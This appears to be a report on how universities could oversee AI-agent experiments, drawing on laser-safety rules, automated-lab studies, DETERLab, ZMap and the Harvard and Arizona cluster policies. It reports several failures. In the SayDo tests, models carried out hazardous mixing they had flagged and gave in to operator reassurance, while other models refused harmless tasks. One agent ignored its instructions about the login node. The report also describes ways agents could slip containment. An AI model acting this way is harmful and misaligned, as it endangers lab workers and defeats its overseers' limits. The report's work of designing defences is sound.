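An agent can also gain access to more systems during a run. If it finds a password for another server in an old configuration file, it can use that server even though nobody has changed the experiment. A laser's class normally changes because someone has modified the equipment, and that person can tell the safety officer. When an agent runs overnight, the officer may learn about the change only from the logs.

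The biggest difficulty is that agents have no equivalent of the maximum permissible exposure (MPE) for lasers. Human eyes are similar enough for one set of limits to work in every laboratory, but a deleted folder that is a minor nuisance for a group with backups could end a doctoral project in a group without them. An officer can count the files an agent may change, the addresses it may contact and the money it may spend, but there is no agreed way to combine those numbers into a dose or to decide what dose is safe. Tests of a model's hacking skills provide some evidence, but don't show what it will do with a particular key in a particular account. A university could still sort experiments into rough tiers by what the agent can access.

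### Registering and stopping an agent

Registration would work for agents if each entry described the whole set-up, including the machine, the accounts and keys, the network access and the person who can stop the run. A laser has a serial number, but a model's name reveals little about an experiment. Georgia Tech's purchasing department tells the laser safety officer about orders for lasers, but it would have no order to report when someone downloads a model.

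An agent safety officer would also need to know how to stop a run. Cutting the power to a laser ends the beam, but if the student in the cloud example closes the agent's program, the 100 machines it started may keep running. The officer would have to revoke the key and shut the machines down, which requires access to the account and preferably a rehearsal before the first run. The officer should also save the logs, because a careless shutdown in the cloud could erase the evidence. Under Oregon's emergency instructions, laser users must likewise switch off the laser and then leave the scene intact for investigators.

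Without an exposure limit, PIs could more easily dispute an agent safety officer's decisions. A laser safety officer can show that a reading exceeds the maximum permissible exposure, but an agent safety officer might have to argue that a key gives more access than the experiment needs, and the PI might reasonably disagree. At Georgia Tech, the laser safety committee has the final say in disagreements over safety rules. A committee for agents would probably hear more disputes, and a halted run should stay halted until the committee decides.

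## Automated laboratories: where an agent's code moves physical equipment

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that uses each result to choose the next experiment. When that software is an agent, it can heat a solvent or move a robot arm, so the work falls within the EHS office's remit. Universities also have rules for chemical reactions left unattended overnight. Most of these rules suit agents too, but they depend on the experimenter knowing in advance what the equipment will do, which may not be possible when an agent chooses the experiments.

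### From a typed request to a reaction

Coscientist, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early example. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system gave OpenAI's GPT-4 four commands, which let it search the web, run Python calculations, look up equipment manuals and run experiments on a liquid handler. A liquid handler is a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between small wells on a plastic plate.

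The researchers asked the agent to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon-based molecules. It read about them online, chose from the available reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the robot. It first used the wrong name for a heating command, then consulted the manual and corrected the program, which ran. Chemical analysis found both intended products. People moved the plates by hand but made none of the decisions.

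In a simpler test, the agent had to identify which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid. It had the robot prepare samples, requested a measurement of the light they absorbed and wrote code to interpret the data. It succeeded after a hint about how colours absorb light.

Coscientist ran its Python calculations in an isolated container to protect the user's computer. That is sensible for calculations, but the container can't be used to check whether the volumes in a robot program are safe to mix.

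*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Toronto system from November 2026 that puts more checks between the agent and the machine. It connects an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to an instrument that separates the components of a sample and identifies them by mass. The agent can't send code to the instrument and can only request a measurement, which ordinary software checks first.

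People prepared a plate of 28 wells to compare ways of making a dye. A researcher approved limits on the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells the agent could use, then separately enabled the agent to act. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and flagged failed samples. The software rejected or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled the agent, and three were identical repeated requests that could have become a loop. The agent once worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

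The weakest control was the procedure for changing limits. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the underlying record without a new approval. This was harmless because each well contained only about 0.2 milligrams of the starting compound. If the limit had been on temperature, the same shortcut would have bypassed an important safety check.

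Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in physical operation. The software checked only whether a request was within the limits and whether the instrument was available. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it did not assess whether an experiment was chemically hazardous.

### Why the safety office has authority here

Workplace safety rules apply to the chemicals, the machines and the people near them. A flammable solvent needs the same precautions whether a student or an agent chose the volume. A university could add agent-run synthesis to the operations that need prior approval under its chemical hygiene plan, without waiting for a new law. The general duty clause may also apply if a robot arm could seriously injure an employee. An EHS office with stop-work authority could halt either kind of experiment without first deciding whether the software counts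 as an agent.

Automation also makes quantity limits like the one at Texas Tech easier to enforce. A liquid handler can't dispense more than people have loaded onto it, so a small supply bottle limits what any program can dispense, as long as someone controls the refills.

However, EHS might not hear about an agent experiment beforehand. In the Toronto system, the researcher who wants the result also approves the limits. That seems reasonable for measuring tiny samples, but for a heated reaction, a university might want a second signature from someone outside the project.

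### Leaving an agent alone with a reaction

OSHA (2013) based the Laboratory Standard's advisory appendix on the 2011 edition of the US National Academies' *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory*, a widely accepted guide to laboratory safety. Because the appendix is only advisory, researchers have to look to their own university's rules on unattended operations, which vary in strictness. Colorado School of Mines' *Unattended Processes* strongly discourages overnight runs, while National University of Singapore chemists may leave an experiment running only when "absolutely necessary".

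Suppose a chemistry student wants an agent to find the best temperature for a reaction in a flammable solvent. A liquid handler in a fume hood will mix small batches, a heating block will warm them, and an instrument will measure the product. After each result, the agent will choose the next temperature and amount of catalyst. The student plans to start the run at six in the evening and go home at seven.

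The first decision is whether to leave the reaction unattended. University of Minnesota's *Unattended Operations* tells researchers to consider what would happen if the laboratory lost power, compressed air, gas or water, or if the system leaked. If they can't control the consequences, they must not leave the procedure unattended. Time-sensitive reactions always need someone present. A chemist with a fixed plan can consider one set of conditions, but our student has to consider the most dangerous combination the agent could choose. If one reagent makes the reaction unsafe to leave, the simplest precaution is to remove it from the robot.

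The list should also include failures of the services the agent depends on. If the internet connection drops or the company hosting the model has an outage just after the agent turns the heater up, the heater could stay at that setting until morning. The equipment should therefore switch itself off when instructions stop arriving. The Toronto agent rereads its saved records after a software restart, so it can continue a campaign. This is convenient for measurements, but a person should inspect a heated reaction before it resumes.

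The University of Minnesota's safety alert *Dangers of: Unattended Operations* (2021) warns that unattended reactions have overheated or overflowed, causing injuries, floods, fires and explosions. It recommends checking the temperature after 10 minutes and again after 30 to see that it is stable. In our example, the student would make both checks before leaving, so they would reveal little about a temperature the agent chose at three in the morning. The student would need an alarm that alerts someone nearby, or a colleague to look in. Oklahoma State University's *Unattended Experiments* already asks for periodic checks, and Western Carolina University's *Laboratory Safety Principles* recommends routine inspections where possible, as well as leaving the lights on and putting a sign on the door.

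The notice beside the experiment also has to change, because one that gives only the starting temperature will be wrong as soon as the agent changes the temperature. It should give the permitted range and every chemical on the robot. Oklahoma State requires the notice to give the hazards, the emergency shutoff procedure and contact information. The National University of Singapore asks for the hazards in plain English and a telephone number where the responsible person can always be reached. Under Minnesota's alert, the last person out and the first person in should compare conditions with the notice.

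The shutoff instructions must explain how to stop the equipment as well as the agent, because commands may already be in the equipment's queue. The Toronto instrument's queue holds up to 20 runs, and the system's emergency stop prevents new submissions. A security guard who smells solvent needs a clearly marked switch that turns off the heater and robot, and should be able to find it without logging in.

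At the University of Alabama in Huntsville, the PI or supervisor must approve after-hours experiments. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* also tells researchers to inform other laboratory members, especially the safety coordinator or manager. If an agent runs the experiment, the PI would need to approve the whole range of permitted conditions, since nobody knows in advance which ones the agent will use.

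Juniata College requires students who work outside normal hours to have another person on the same floor and within shouting distance. An overnight agent run keeps the student away from a possible accident, but it removes the person most likely to notice an odd smell or a cracked tube.

### Tests of models' laboratory safety knowledge

A model that reliably recognised hazards could replace some of that human attention. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, the highest score was 67.85%. GPT-4o-mini achieved it partly because it wrote longer lists, which had more chances to match the experts'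 answers. These models are now old, and a written test doesn't show how a model will act when it controls a robot.

*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify hazards and plan a safe response in 164 tasks, using pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall safety score of any model in the main results, 53.7 out of 100, compared with 87.3 for trained people. The score combines several measures, including how closely a model's list of hazards matches the annotators' list, so 53.7 does not mean that almost half of the plans were unsafe. GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in 32.9% of the higher-risk tasks, compared with 5.5% for people. Models often overlooked transparent glassware, which is common in chemistry laboratories.

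The newest test suggests that recognising a hazard is only part of the problem. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on ordinary instructions in eleven scenes with a hidden hazard, six in a laboratory and five in a kitchen. In one scene, the model was told to make up a buffer solution, but the two stock bottles contained bleach and hydrochloric acid, which release chlorine gas when mixed. The models sometimes answered questions about an imagined robot and sometimes controlled a simulated robot arm. In the hazardous version of each task, the safe response was to decline and tell someone.

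The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the question-and-answer trials and 47% of the trials with the simulated arm. On the laboratory tasks alone, the rate rose from 14% to 42%. The rise came entirely from three models whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80% and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% across the test's six settings, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10%.

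In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model had identified the hazard before acting. In one buffer trial, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the mixture would produce chlorine, then poured it anyway. Reassurance from the operator also reversed some refusals. In one task, DeepSeek initially declined to put a *Salmonella* culture in a refrigerator meant for reagents, but after reassurance it complied in nine out of ten trials with the simulated arm. The two GPT models never did, but they left 32% (Sol) and 41% (Astra) of the harmless laboratory tasks unfinished. A researcher who loses a night's work to unnecessary refusals may be tempted to switch to a less cautious model.

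Eleven simulated tasks can't provide an accident rate for real laboratories, especially when each task deliberately includes a hazard. The results are still a good reason for an EHS office to ask which model a group is using, and to ask again when it changes. They also make it hard to justify relying on the model as the main safeguard, since the operator offering reassurance may be the student who wants the experiment to continue.

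### Limits outside the agent

Several published designs put the safeguards in separate software. In *PUDA* (2026), the agent can choose a named command and supply its settings, but it can't rewrite the code that controls the device. People review that code beforehand. A laboratory can also require human approval before the agent heats a reactor, applies a voltage or uses up samples. A safety officer would find PUDA easier to inspect than Coscientist because PUDA's list of possible commands doesn't change between runs.

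A permitted command can still be dangerous if the robot uses the wrong bottle. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into automatic checks. Its software tracks each container's contents, volume and temperature, and can block or change an action before the robot carries it out. Its creators tested the design on 70 unsafe cases, 16 of which needed kinds of check it lacked. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) proposes running each procedure in a simulation first, which could catch a collision or a known hazardous mixture. It also matches the code to video of the run, which would help people investigate a near miss. Both approaches depend on accurate information, so a mislabelled bottle could defeat either.

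*Safe-SDL* (2026) adds a controller that adjusts the agent's commands as conditions change. Suppose a reaction must stay below 80 °C. The distance from the limit is h = 80 − T, where T is the current temperature. The controller allows h to shrink only in proportion to its size, which means that the temperature must satisfy

dT/dt ≤ γ(80 − T)

where γ is a constant that the designers choose. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the reaction may warm by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C but by only 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. When the agent asks for more heat than this, the controller substitutes the closest setting that obeys the rule. The guarantee holds only if the controller's model of the reaction is accurate and the equipment can influence the temperature strongly enough. If the reaction produces its own heat, switching off the heater may not be sufficient.

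A hardware interlock is cruder, but it can work even if the agent, the controlling computer and the network have all failed. Oklahoma State tells researchers to fit heated oil baths that run unattended with over-temperature cutoffs, which can cut the power at a temperature set by hand. The agent must have no way to change that setting, and someone should test the cutoff before the first overnight run. For the student's experiment, a cutoff on the heating block would be a better first purchase than a safer AI model.

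A person giving instructions remotely may never have entered the laboratory. Coscientist's code also ran at Emerald Cloud Lab, which carries out experiments for remote users. In that test, the instrument injected an air bubble along with a caffeine sample, a minor fault that the agent's code had no check for. The Toronto system requires users to log in, limits them to their own projects and attributes each action to an account holder. This helps identify whose agent did something, but it doesn't show that the person understands the hazards. A university could require remote users to complete the same training as people at the bench and to name someone on site who can reach the equipment. It would also need to screen what they ask the laboratory to make, since a qualified user's agent can still request something dangerous. Because of concerns about misuse, Boiko and colleagues delayed the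 full release of Coscientist's code, data and prompts until the United States had developed regulations for AI in science.

### Where this authority ends

The Toronto agent can also search the web, run Python code and write to a database of experiments. An EHS office could stop the instrument for a safety reason, but if the agent deleted another group's measurements, research computing or information security would have to restore them and block the account.

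Some changes to data create physical hazards. In several of Alt's laboratory tasks, the robot had to check a sample database to learn that a vessel held bacteria or bleach. If an agent altered such a record, the next person might pour the contents into the wrong container. An EHS office could therefore reasonably ask who and what can edit the database. That reasoning would not extend to an agent that trains language models on a cluster in another building, even if it damaged other people's files.

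## Earlier university experiments with self-spreading code and internet-wide scanning

University computer scientists ran experiments that could disrupt other people's machines decades before language models could write code. EHS offices had no obvious role in this work, so universities relied on computing rules, special test facilities and the researchers' own conventions. These safeguards worked best when researchers could predict what their program would do and which computers it would contact, which is harder with an agent.

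### The Morris worm and Cornell's computing rules

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris Jr., a graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm, an independent program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread across the internet to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of California at Berkeley and many other places. Cornell's provost appointed a commission to investigate, which concluded that Morris had acted alone and with "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences, according to *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith 1989), an article in the university's newspaper.

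*A nice summary of the Cornell report* (Comer, 1989) reposts an article listing the Cornell commission's findings on Morris's worm. The worm infected thousands of computers, although the commission could not confirm the widely reported figure of 6,000. Morris probably meant it to spread widely but not to destroy data, and there was no evidence that he wanted it to replicate uncontrollably. After it spread, he made only minimal efforts to halt it and told nobody in authority. He had discussed computer security with other students, but nobody else at Cornell knew about the worm. The university first learned of his involvement when the Washington Post called its news service.

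Morris had violated the computer science department's policies against computer abuse. He had a copy of them but had apparently skipped the orientation meetings that explained them. An undated version of the department's rules, which may differ from the one Morris received, survives in a 1994 collection, in a file named after Eastern Illinois University (1994), whose policy comes first. It restricts the department's computers to research and teaching directed by its staff, and says users should plan their work so that it does not harm other users. Trying to obtain privileges without authorisation could lead to expulsion. But the rules don't explain how to test a self-spreading program safely, or whom to call if one escapes.

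The commission recommended that a committee write a university-wide policy on computer abuse, because computers were in use all over the campus and the existing policies covered centralised facilities. It proposed no specific changes to the department's policies. It also acknowledged that Morris had received "no clear guidance" from his peers and mentors on whether people who found security flaws in the Unix operating system should report them, a question on which universities and vendors disagreed. The commission found it hard to blame Morris for keeping quiet about the flaws, but it did not excuse him for exploiting them.

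An outside investigation might have been harder on Cornell. All six members of the commission came from the university, including its vice president for information technologies, who led the inquiry, and one of its lawyers. Morris declined to be interviewed, on legal advice, so they relied largely on computer files, telephone records and interviews with other people. Still, their central finding is plausible, because a requirement for prior approval would probably not have stopped a student who told nobody what he was doing. Cornell later suspended Morris. *Cornell Suspends Computer Student* reported that this was an academic decision, separate from any legal proceedings.

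Clearer rules could do more for a student who wants to run a risky experiment responsibly. Even the obvious precaution of testing the program on an isolated network first might have given Morris false confidence. Doug McIlroy, who helped develop Unix, argued in an email that G (2017) quoted in an online discussion that such a test would have "proved" the worm safe, because everything would have gone quiet once every machine was infected. Half in jest, he added that Cornell should have punished Morris for not appreciating exponentials.

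If the number of copies doubles every minute, a worm infects a test network of 16 machines in four minutes, then stops because it has run out of machines. The test therefore doesn't show that the worm would stop on a large open network, where it could make over 1,000 copies in ten minutes and over a million in twenty.

### How DETER admitted dangerous code

Security researchers sometimes need to run malicious code, because a defence against worms has to be tested on something that behaves like a worm. DETER, later called DETERLab, was a shared testbed built for such experiments. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) ran it, and some of the equipment was at Berkeley. USC Information Sciences Institute (2026) reports that 389 research teams from 278 institutions used it over about 20 years.

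*A two-constraint approach to risky cybersecurity experiment management* (Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2008) argued that completely isolating a testbed, the simplest way to contain dangerous code, makes experiments hard to set up, observe and control. Isolation also rules out research that needs some contact with the internet, and a design mistake or forgotten connection can defeat it.

One proposal for containment was that the researcher limit what the program does and the testbed's operators limit what the testbed allows. The testbed has to provide all the containment if nobody can guarantee anything about the program's behaviour, but the operators can safely allow more contact with the outside if the researcher can guarantee some limits.

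In one example, a researcher studying how worms spread designs a worm that shuts itself down unless it receives a signal every 30 seconds. A computer inside the testbed sends the signal, and the operators block the signal from leaving, so any copy that escapes will stop within 30 seconds. A fast worm could still spread a long way in that time, so the researcher also limits each copy to sending one message per signal. With both limits, the worm can spread by only one generation outside the testbed.

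The limit on messages would be fine for studying how a worm chooses its next target, but it would ruin an experiment on how quickly it spreads. To measure speed, the researcher could remove the limit and instead confine the worm to addresses that work only inside the testbed. Since both sides have written down their limits, the researcher can see which ones would distort the results and propose others that are equally safe.

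The arrangement depends on how reliable the researcher's guarantees are. Wroclawski and colleagues considered a researcher's belief that a program will stay within a limit very weak evidence, even if the program had done so before, and accepted belief alone only when the risk was very low. It is better to generate the code with a tool that builds in the limit, or to have someone check the code. Enforcing the limit from outside the program may be best, for instance by restricting which operating system functions it can use. They also planned for the testbed to monitor each limit throughout the experiment. If the program broke one, the response could range from sending an email to shutting the experiment down.

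DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support* turned much of this proposal into instructions for users. Researchers first had to describe the experiment and its risks to the staff and get their permission. Without it, the system rejected risky experiments. Researchers then filled in a web form on whether the experiment used malware (including any they had written themselves), what type it was and whether it could spread by itself.

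Researchers who needed the internet had to list each outside address their experiment would contact, along with the port (a number identifying a service at that address) and the communication protocol. A firewall blocked everything else, and users had no administrator rights on the machine that ran it. If researchers couldn't name the addresses in advance, they had to explain their design to the staff, who would help them look for a safe alternative.

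DETERLab's logging rules would suit agents less well. The firewall machine recorded prohibited traffic but usually not the traffic the researcher had listed on the form, although staff could log more when an experiment used malware. This makes sense if the listed connections are predictable. But an agent could misuse an approved connection, for instance by uploading private files to a permitted server, so an agent experiment should log permitted traffic too.

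DETERLab has marked these instructions as deprecated and directs users to a newer platform. Its successor is SPHERE, a public testbed funded by the National Science Foundation, according to *Security and Privacy Heterogeneous Environment for Reproducible Experimentation* from the USC Information Sciences Institute (ISI). ISI built SPHERE with Northeastern University and the University of Utah, and it runs on ISI's Merge software. In *SPHERE* (2026), ISI invites researchers to run malware and other adversarial programs there safely. The plans include about ten servers with graphics processors for security research that involves machine learning, according to USENIX, a computing association. A university that wants to study risky agents may therefore be able to use a shared facility instead of building its own.

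### ZMap and the people on the receiving end

Researchers can't learn how the real internet is configured from a closed testbed. ZMap, which University of Michigan researchers released in 2013, can check almost every public address in IPv4, the internet's older addressing system, from a single computer in under 45 minutes. It sends a small packet to a chosen port at each address and records which addresses respond. Its creators couldn't ask billions of address holders for permission, so they tried to make the scans easy to recognise and refuse.

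The researchers first asked the local network administrators whether the campus network and its internet provider could handle the traffic. They also warned the IT teams that might receive complaints. They gave the scanning computers names that identified them as part of a research project. Anyone who entered one of the computers' addresses in a browser found a page that explained the scans and gave a contact email. Recipients of the scans could ask to be excluded from future ones.

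The team also recommended scanning no more than the research required and spreading out the traffic. ZMap contacts addresses in random order so no single network receives a sudden burst. For their largest surveys, the researchers slowed each scan to 12 hours and sent the packets from 64 addresses.

The team ran about 200 scans in a year and heard from 145 recipients. Most warned that the researchers' machines might be infected or politely asked to be left out. The team excluded 91 organisations and individuals, together holding 0.11% of public IPv4 addresses. Fifteen people threatened legal action or retaliation, and on two occasions someone flooded the university's network with traffic, which its internet provider blocked. According to a talk description on InfoconDB, someone also mistook the scans for an Iranian attack on American banks, and the FBI visited the researchers.

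These figures suggest the scans caused few serious problems, but they can't show that everyone else agreed to them. Many recipients probably never noticed. They could opt out afterwards, which is weaker than consent but more than Morris had offered anyone.

In *Ten Years of ZMap* (2024), Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues still considered the original practices sound. They also advised researchers to check first whether existing data would answer their question, then test new scanning code on their own systems and start with small experiments. Even a harmless scan can look like a failed login in the recipient's logs, so researchers should find out what recipients will see. The team now verifies opt-out requests and lets them expire after one or two years, since addresses change hands.

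Durumeric and colleagues warned against treating the practices as requirements, or as proof that a study is ethical. For example, a researcher tracking an attacker might have good reason not to label the scans. A university could still require its researchers to follow the practices unless someone outside the project approved an exception. Such a rule would affect only a small share of the world's scanning. In early 2024, ZMap accounted for 35.4% of packets in internet-wide scans using TCP, a common internet protocol, but none of the 100 networks sending the most ZMap traffic belonged to a university.

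### Can researchers specify an agent experiment in advance?

Morris gave nobody a chance to examine his plans. DETERLab and ZMap users could describe their experiments in some detail before starting. Researchers using agents can supply some of the same information, but the agents' actions are the part they are least able to predict.

| Question before the run | DETERLab malware experiment | ZMap scan | Agent experiment |
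|---|---|---|---|
| What will the program do? | Run a declared type of malware | Send a chosen type of packet | Pursue a task with certain tools; the steps are unknown |
| Which outside computers will it contact? | Listed addresses and ports | A chosen range, minus opt-outs | Predictable only if a firewall or fixed tool restricts it |
| How much traffic will it send? | Depends on the experiment; the researcher can set a limit | Depends on the chosen rate and range | Unknown unless something outside the agent limits it |
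| When will it stop? | At a limit, or when staff end it | When it has covered the range | At a time or spending limit, or when someone ends it |

A ZMap user can tell the operators of other networks almost exactly how much traffic to expect. The Michigan team calculated that even with ZMap scanning at full speed, a block of 256 addresses would receive one 40-byte packet about every 10.6 seconds. A researcher who gives an agent a command line and an internet connection can't predict its traffic that precisely, because the agent might visit a page once or write a program that requests it 1,000 times.

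Under the DETER scheme, an instruction in the agent's prompt provides little more than a belief that the agent will comply, and nobody can check all the code beforehand because the agent writes much of it during the run. Researchers who rely only on the agent's instructions should treat the experiment as unconstrained and depend on the testbed for all containment.

Researchers can specify limits on an agent when those limits are enforced from outside it. For example, a doctoral student might want an agent to survey how many university websites still accept an outdated form of encryption. With an unrestricted command line, the agent might come across an interesting server and try a default password to learn more about it. The student's public notice, which promised only a brief connection to each website, would then be false. The agent might also contact a university that had opted out.

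The student could avoid this by giving the agent a scanning program that people have reviewed and the agent can't change. The agent could choose which part of the approved list to survey next and analyse the results, but the program would make the connections, limit their rate and skip the opt-outs. The agent would also need to run somewhere it couldn't open other connections itself. The student still wouldn't know the order of the scans, but could tell the network administrators the most connections any website would receive. The PI would then approve a range, as in the overnight chemistry example.

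A laboratory could also adapt DETER's worm signal for agents. A server inside the laboratory could issue the agent a password that expires after ten minutes, and renew it only while the experiment stays within its limits. An agent that had copied the password elsewhere would soon lose access. But this would not stop a program already running on an outside machine, or an agent that had found another password.

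Some research questions can't be studied under such restrictions. For example, a short list of approved methods would largely determine the result of a study on which methods an agent chooses when it attacks a network. A closed copy of the network would leave the agent free to choose while keeping outsiders safe, but it would be less useful for studying how agents perform when they test the security of a live campus network, where real users and forgotten machines are part of the problem. The people responsible for the live systems would have to agree to such a test and be ready to stop it.

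Even a closed testbed needs an outside connection if the agent uses a commercial model. Limiting that connection to the model company's address may not be enough, because some companies also offer web search that runs on their own servers. The agent could use it to reach the web without breaking the firewall's rule. The researcher would have to turn such features off or run a downloadable model inside the testbed.

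McIlroy's remark about the worm suggests that a successful trial in a closed network also provides limited reassurance. Such a trial can't show what an agent would do if it found a route to the internet.

Agents will sometimes need a network address that is not on the approved list, perhaps to download missing software. DETER's designers found that their testbed could not detect when researchers began using an existing experiment for a new purpose, so they attached limits to the experiment as a whole and let users request changes while it ran. An agent could likewise pause and request another address. Someone would have to decide whether the request was reasonable, so a run might have to wait overnight.

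## Rules for agents on shared research clusters: Arizona and Southern California

Researchers had to describe malware experiments to DETERLab's staff before running them there. General-purpose research clusters accept programs without that kind of review, and many researchers already use agents on them. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) found that about a fifth of the users observed on Harvard University's cluster in July 2026 were running coding agents. The University of Arizona now prohibits autonomous workflows on its cluster, while the University of Southern California (USC) allows agents but checks their actions automatically.

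### How one account can affect thousands of people

A cluster has two main kinds of computer, login nodes and compute nodes. Researchers sign in to login nodes to edit files, install software and prepare their work. Heavy computation belongs on the compute nodes. To use them, a researcher submits a job, which is a request to run a program with a certain number of processors, amount of memory and maximum running time. A program called the scheduler, often Slurm, queues the jobs, starts each one when suitable nodes are free, and ends any that reach their time limit.

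Login nodes are easier to overload because people share them without reserving anything. A draft of the *AI agent guide* for users of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, explains that when 100 people are active on a login node, each has the equivalent of about one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory, much less than a recent laptop offers. If an agent starts training a model there, everyone else's commands slow down.

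All the nodes also share file systems, so an agent can disrupt other users' work without doing much computing. For example, if a student asks an agent to find a lost data file, the agent may search every folder it can open, sending the storage system separate requests for the files' names, sizes and permissions. Zheng and colleagues warn that one agent searching a large set of folders can overload the server that handles these requests and slow down every other user. A storage quota would not prevent this, because the agent has not stored anything.

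Agents can also overload the scheduler. Some check whether a job has finished and, as soon as they get an answer, check again. At Harvard, agents made 3.18 scheduler queries for every job they submitted, compared with 1.87 for people. LUMI's draft forbids tools that query the scheduler every few seconds, because they can make it stop responding. LUMI had already blocked users who overloaded its services, though not necessarily with agents, until they could show that they had corrected their tools.

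The Harvard figures cover 7 July to 1 August 2026. Agent users made up 19.5% of the people observed but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs. A typical agent issued 3.53 commands a minute, about 20 times the human rate. Agents also ran about 101 commands per user that delete files without asking for confirmation, compared with 18 for people working by hand. Many of these deletions were probably routine cleanup, and researchers who adopt agents may have been heavier users of the cluster anyway, so the figures don't measure accidents. More worrying, when a command took the name of the folder to delete from a variable, the variable was empty 3.5% of the time, which pointed the command at the top of the whole file system. Permissions protect most of what is there, but they may not protect folders that several members of a research group can change.

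Harvard had rules for agents during almost all of this period. Harvard FASRC's *Cluster Computing* (2026), a page from the university's research computing unit, dates them to 8 July, the day after the measurements began. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* makes account holders responsible for their agents and tells them to monitor sessions actively and limit the number of agents on login nodes. Zheng and colleagues still found agents running computations on login nodes. There are no comparable measurements from before July, so it is unknown whether the rules had reduced the problem.

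### What Arizona prohibits

The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* is a short policy for its research clusters. Agents may not run commands or operate jobs unless the user has explicitly approved what they are doing. Nobody may leave an agent in unattended control of commands, files, jobs or network activity.

A table in the policy sorts uses by how much control the user keeps. Researchers may train models, run chatbots and use coding assistants that suggest or edit code under supervision. An agent may execute commands if the user reviews and approves them, but it may not submit jobs independently, start other agents or loop autonomously. The policy also prohibits heavy agent activity on login nodes and unsupervised operations that could destroy files or seriously affect the system.

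The policy prohibits "autonomous iterative AI workflows" without defining them. A longer document, the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, does define them. It describes agentic AI as an AI-enabled application or model that can execute system actions for a user, such as running commands, changing files, submitting jobs or using the network. In an autonomous workflow, the user lets such a system act repeatedly, without a human approving each action, until it reaches an objective, condition or threshold the user has set.

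The university may never have adopted the longer document, which has no date, version number or record of approval. The shorter text appears in the cluster's online documentation. The university probably posted it after 29 July 2026, when the University of Arizona's *Policies*, an index of the cluster's rules, had no entry for agents. Both documents open with the same statement of purpose, which suggests that one was based on the other. A researcher should treat the shorter text as the rule and the longer one as evidence of what the cluster's staff mean by it.

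Two notable provisions appear only in the longer document. The first rejects safeguards that exist only in prompts or agent instructions, so telling the agent to ask before it deletes anything would not count as human oversight.

An experiment at University College Dublin supports this rule. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that designed image-recognition models on a shared cluster. Its written instructions prohibited training on the login node, but it tried twice in the early weeks. The researchers then added a small program that rejected training commands unless they came from a scheduled job.

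Arizona rejects prompt-only safeguards, but its longer document does not say that technical ones, such as a sandbox, would be enough. A sandbox limits the damage, but the agent would still be acting without individual approval, so the workflow would remain prohibited.

The other provision lets staff end a run before they know what the user intended. The posted policy already allows them to stop an agent when its behaviour creates, or reasonably appears likely to create, a risk to the system, its data or other users. The longer document also allows them to act when activity looks like that of an autonomous or poorly supervised agent. They contact the user afterwards, when practical, to find out what happened.

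This is a form of stop-work authority, which is sensible on a shared machine because staff who see an unfamiliar process deleting files can't wait for a student to answer an email. But staff will sometimes stop legitimate work, since a person's own script may submit a new job every few minutes and look much like an agent from outside. If the stopped job had been running for days without saving its progress, the researcher could lose all of it. Neither Arizona text specifies how the user can appeal or who decides whether the run may resume.

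### Three tests of the definition

Arizona permits conventional hyperparameter searches as traditional machine learning, so they should be an easy case. Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training a model, such as the learning rate. For example, a student might write a script that submits 60 jobs, each with a different combination of settings. Nobody approves the jobs one at a time, but no AI system chooses them.

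A more efficient search is harder to classify. In Bayesian optimisation, a statistical model uses the scores so far to predict which settings to try next. The program submits a job with those settings, adds the new score to its data and repeats until it reaches a target. This closely resembles one of the longer document's examples of an autonomous workflow, in which an AI system submits jobs based on previous results. The document also permits statistical learning and says that a machine learning workload does not make a program agentic, but that seems to refer to the model the student is training, not to a second model that decides what to run. Arizona's staff would presumably allow the search, which people were running long before language models. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, avoids the question by explicitly allowing hyperparameter tuning on its cluster.

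Suppose the student replaces the statistical model with a language model that can only return two numbers. An ordinary script checks that both are within a permitted range, then submits the job. Arizona's definition would probably cover this, because an AI system is choosing and resubmitting work without approval. But the program can't do anything that the Bayesian search couldn't. The risk to the cluster depends on what the model's output can do, and two numbers in a fixed range are far safer than code.

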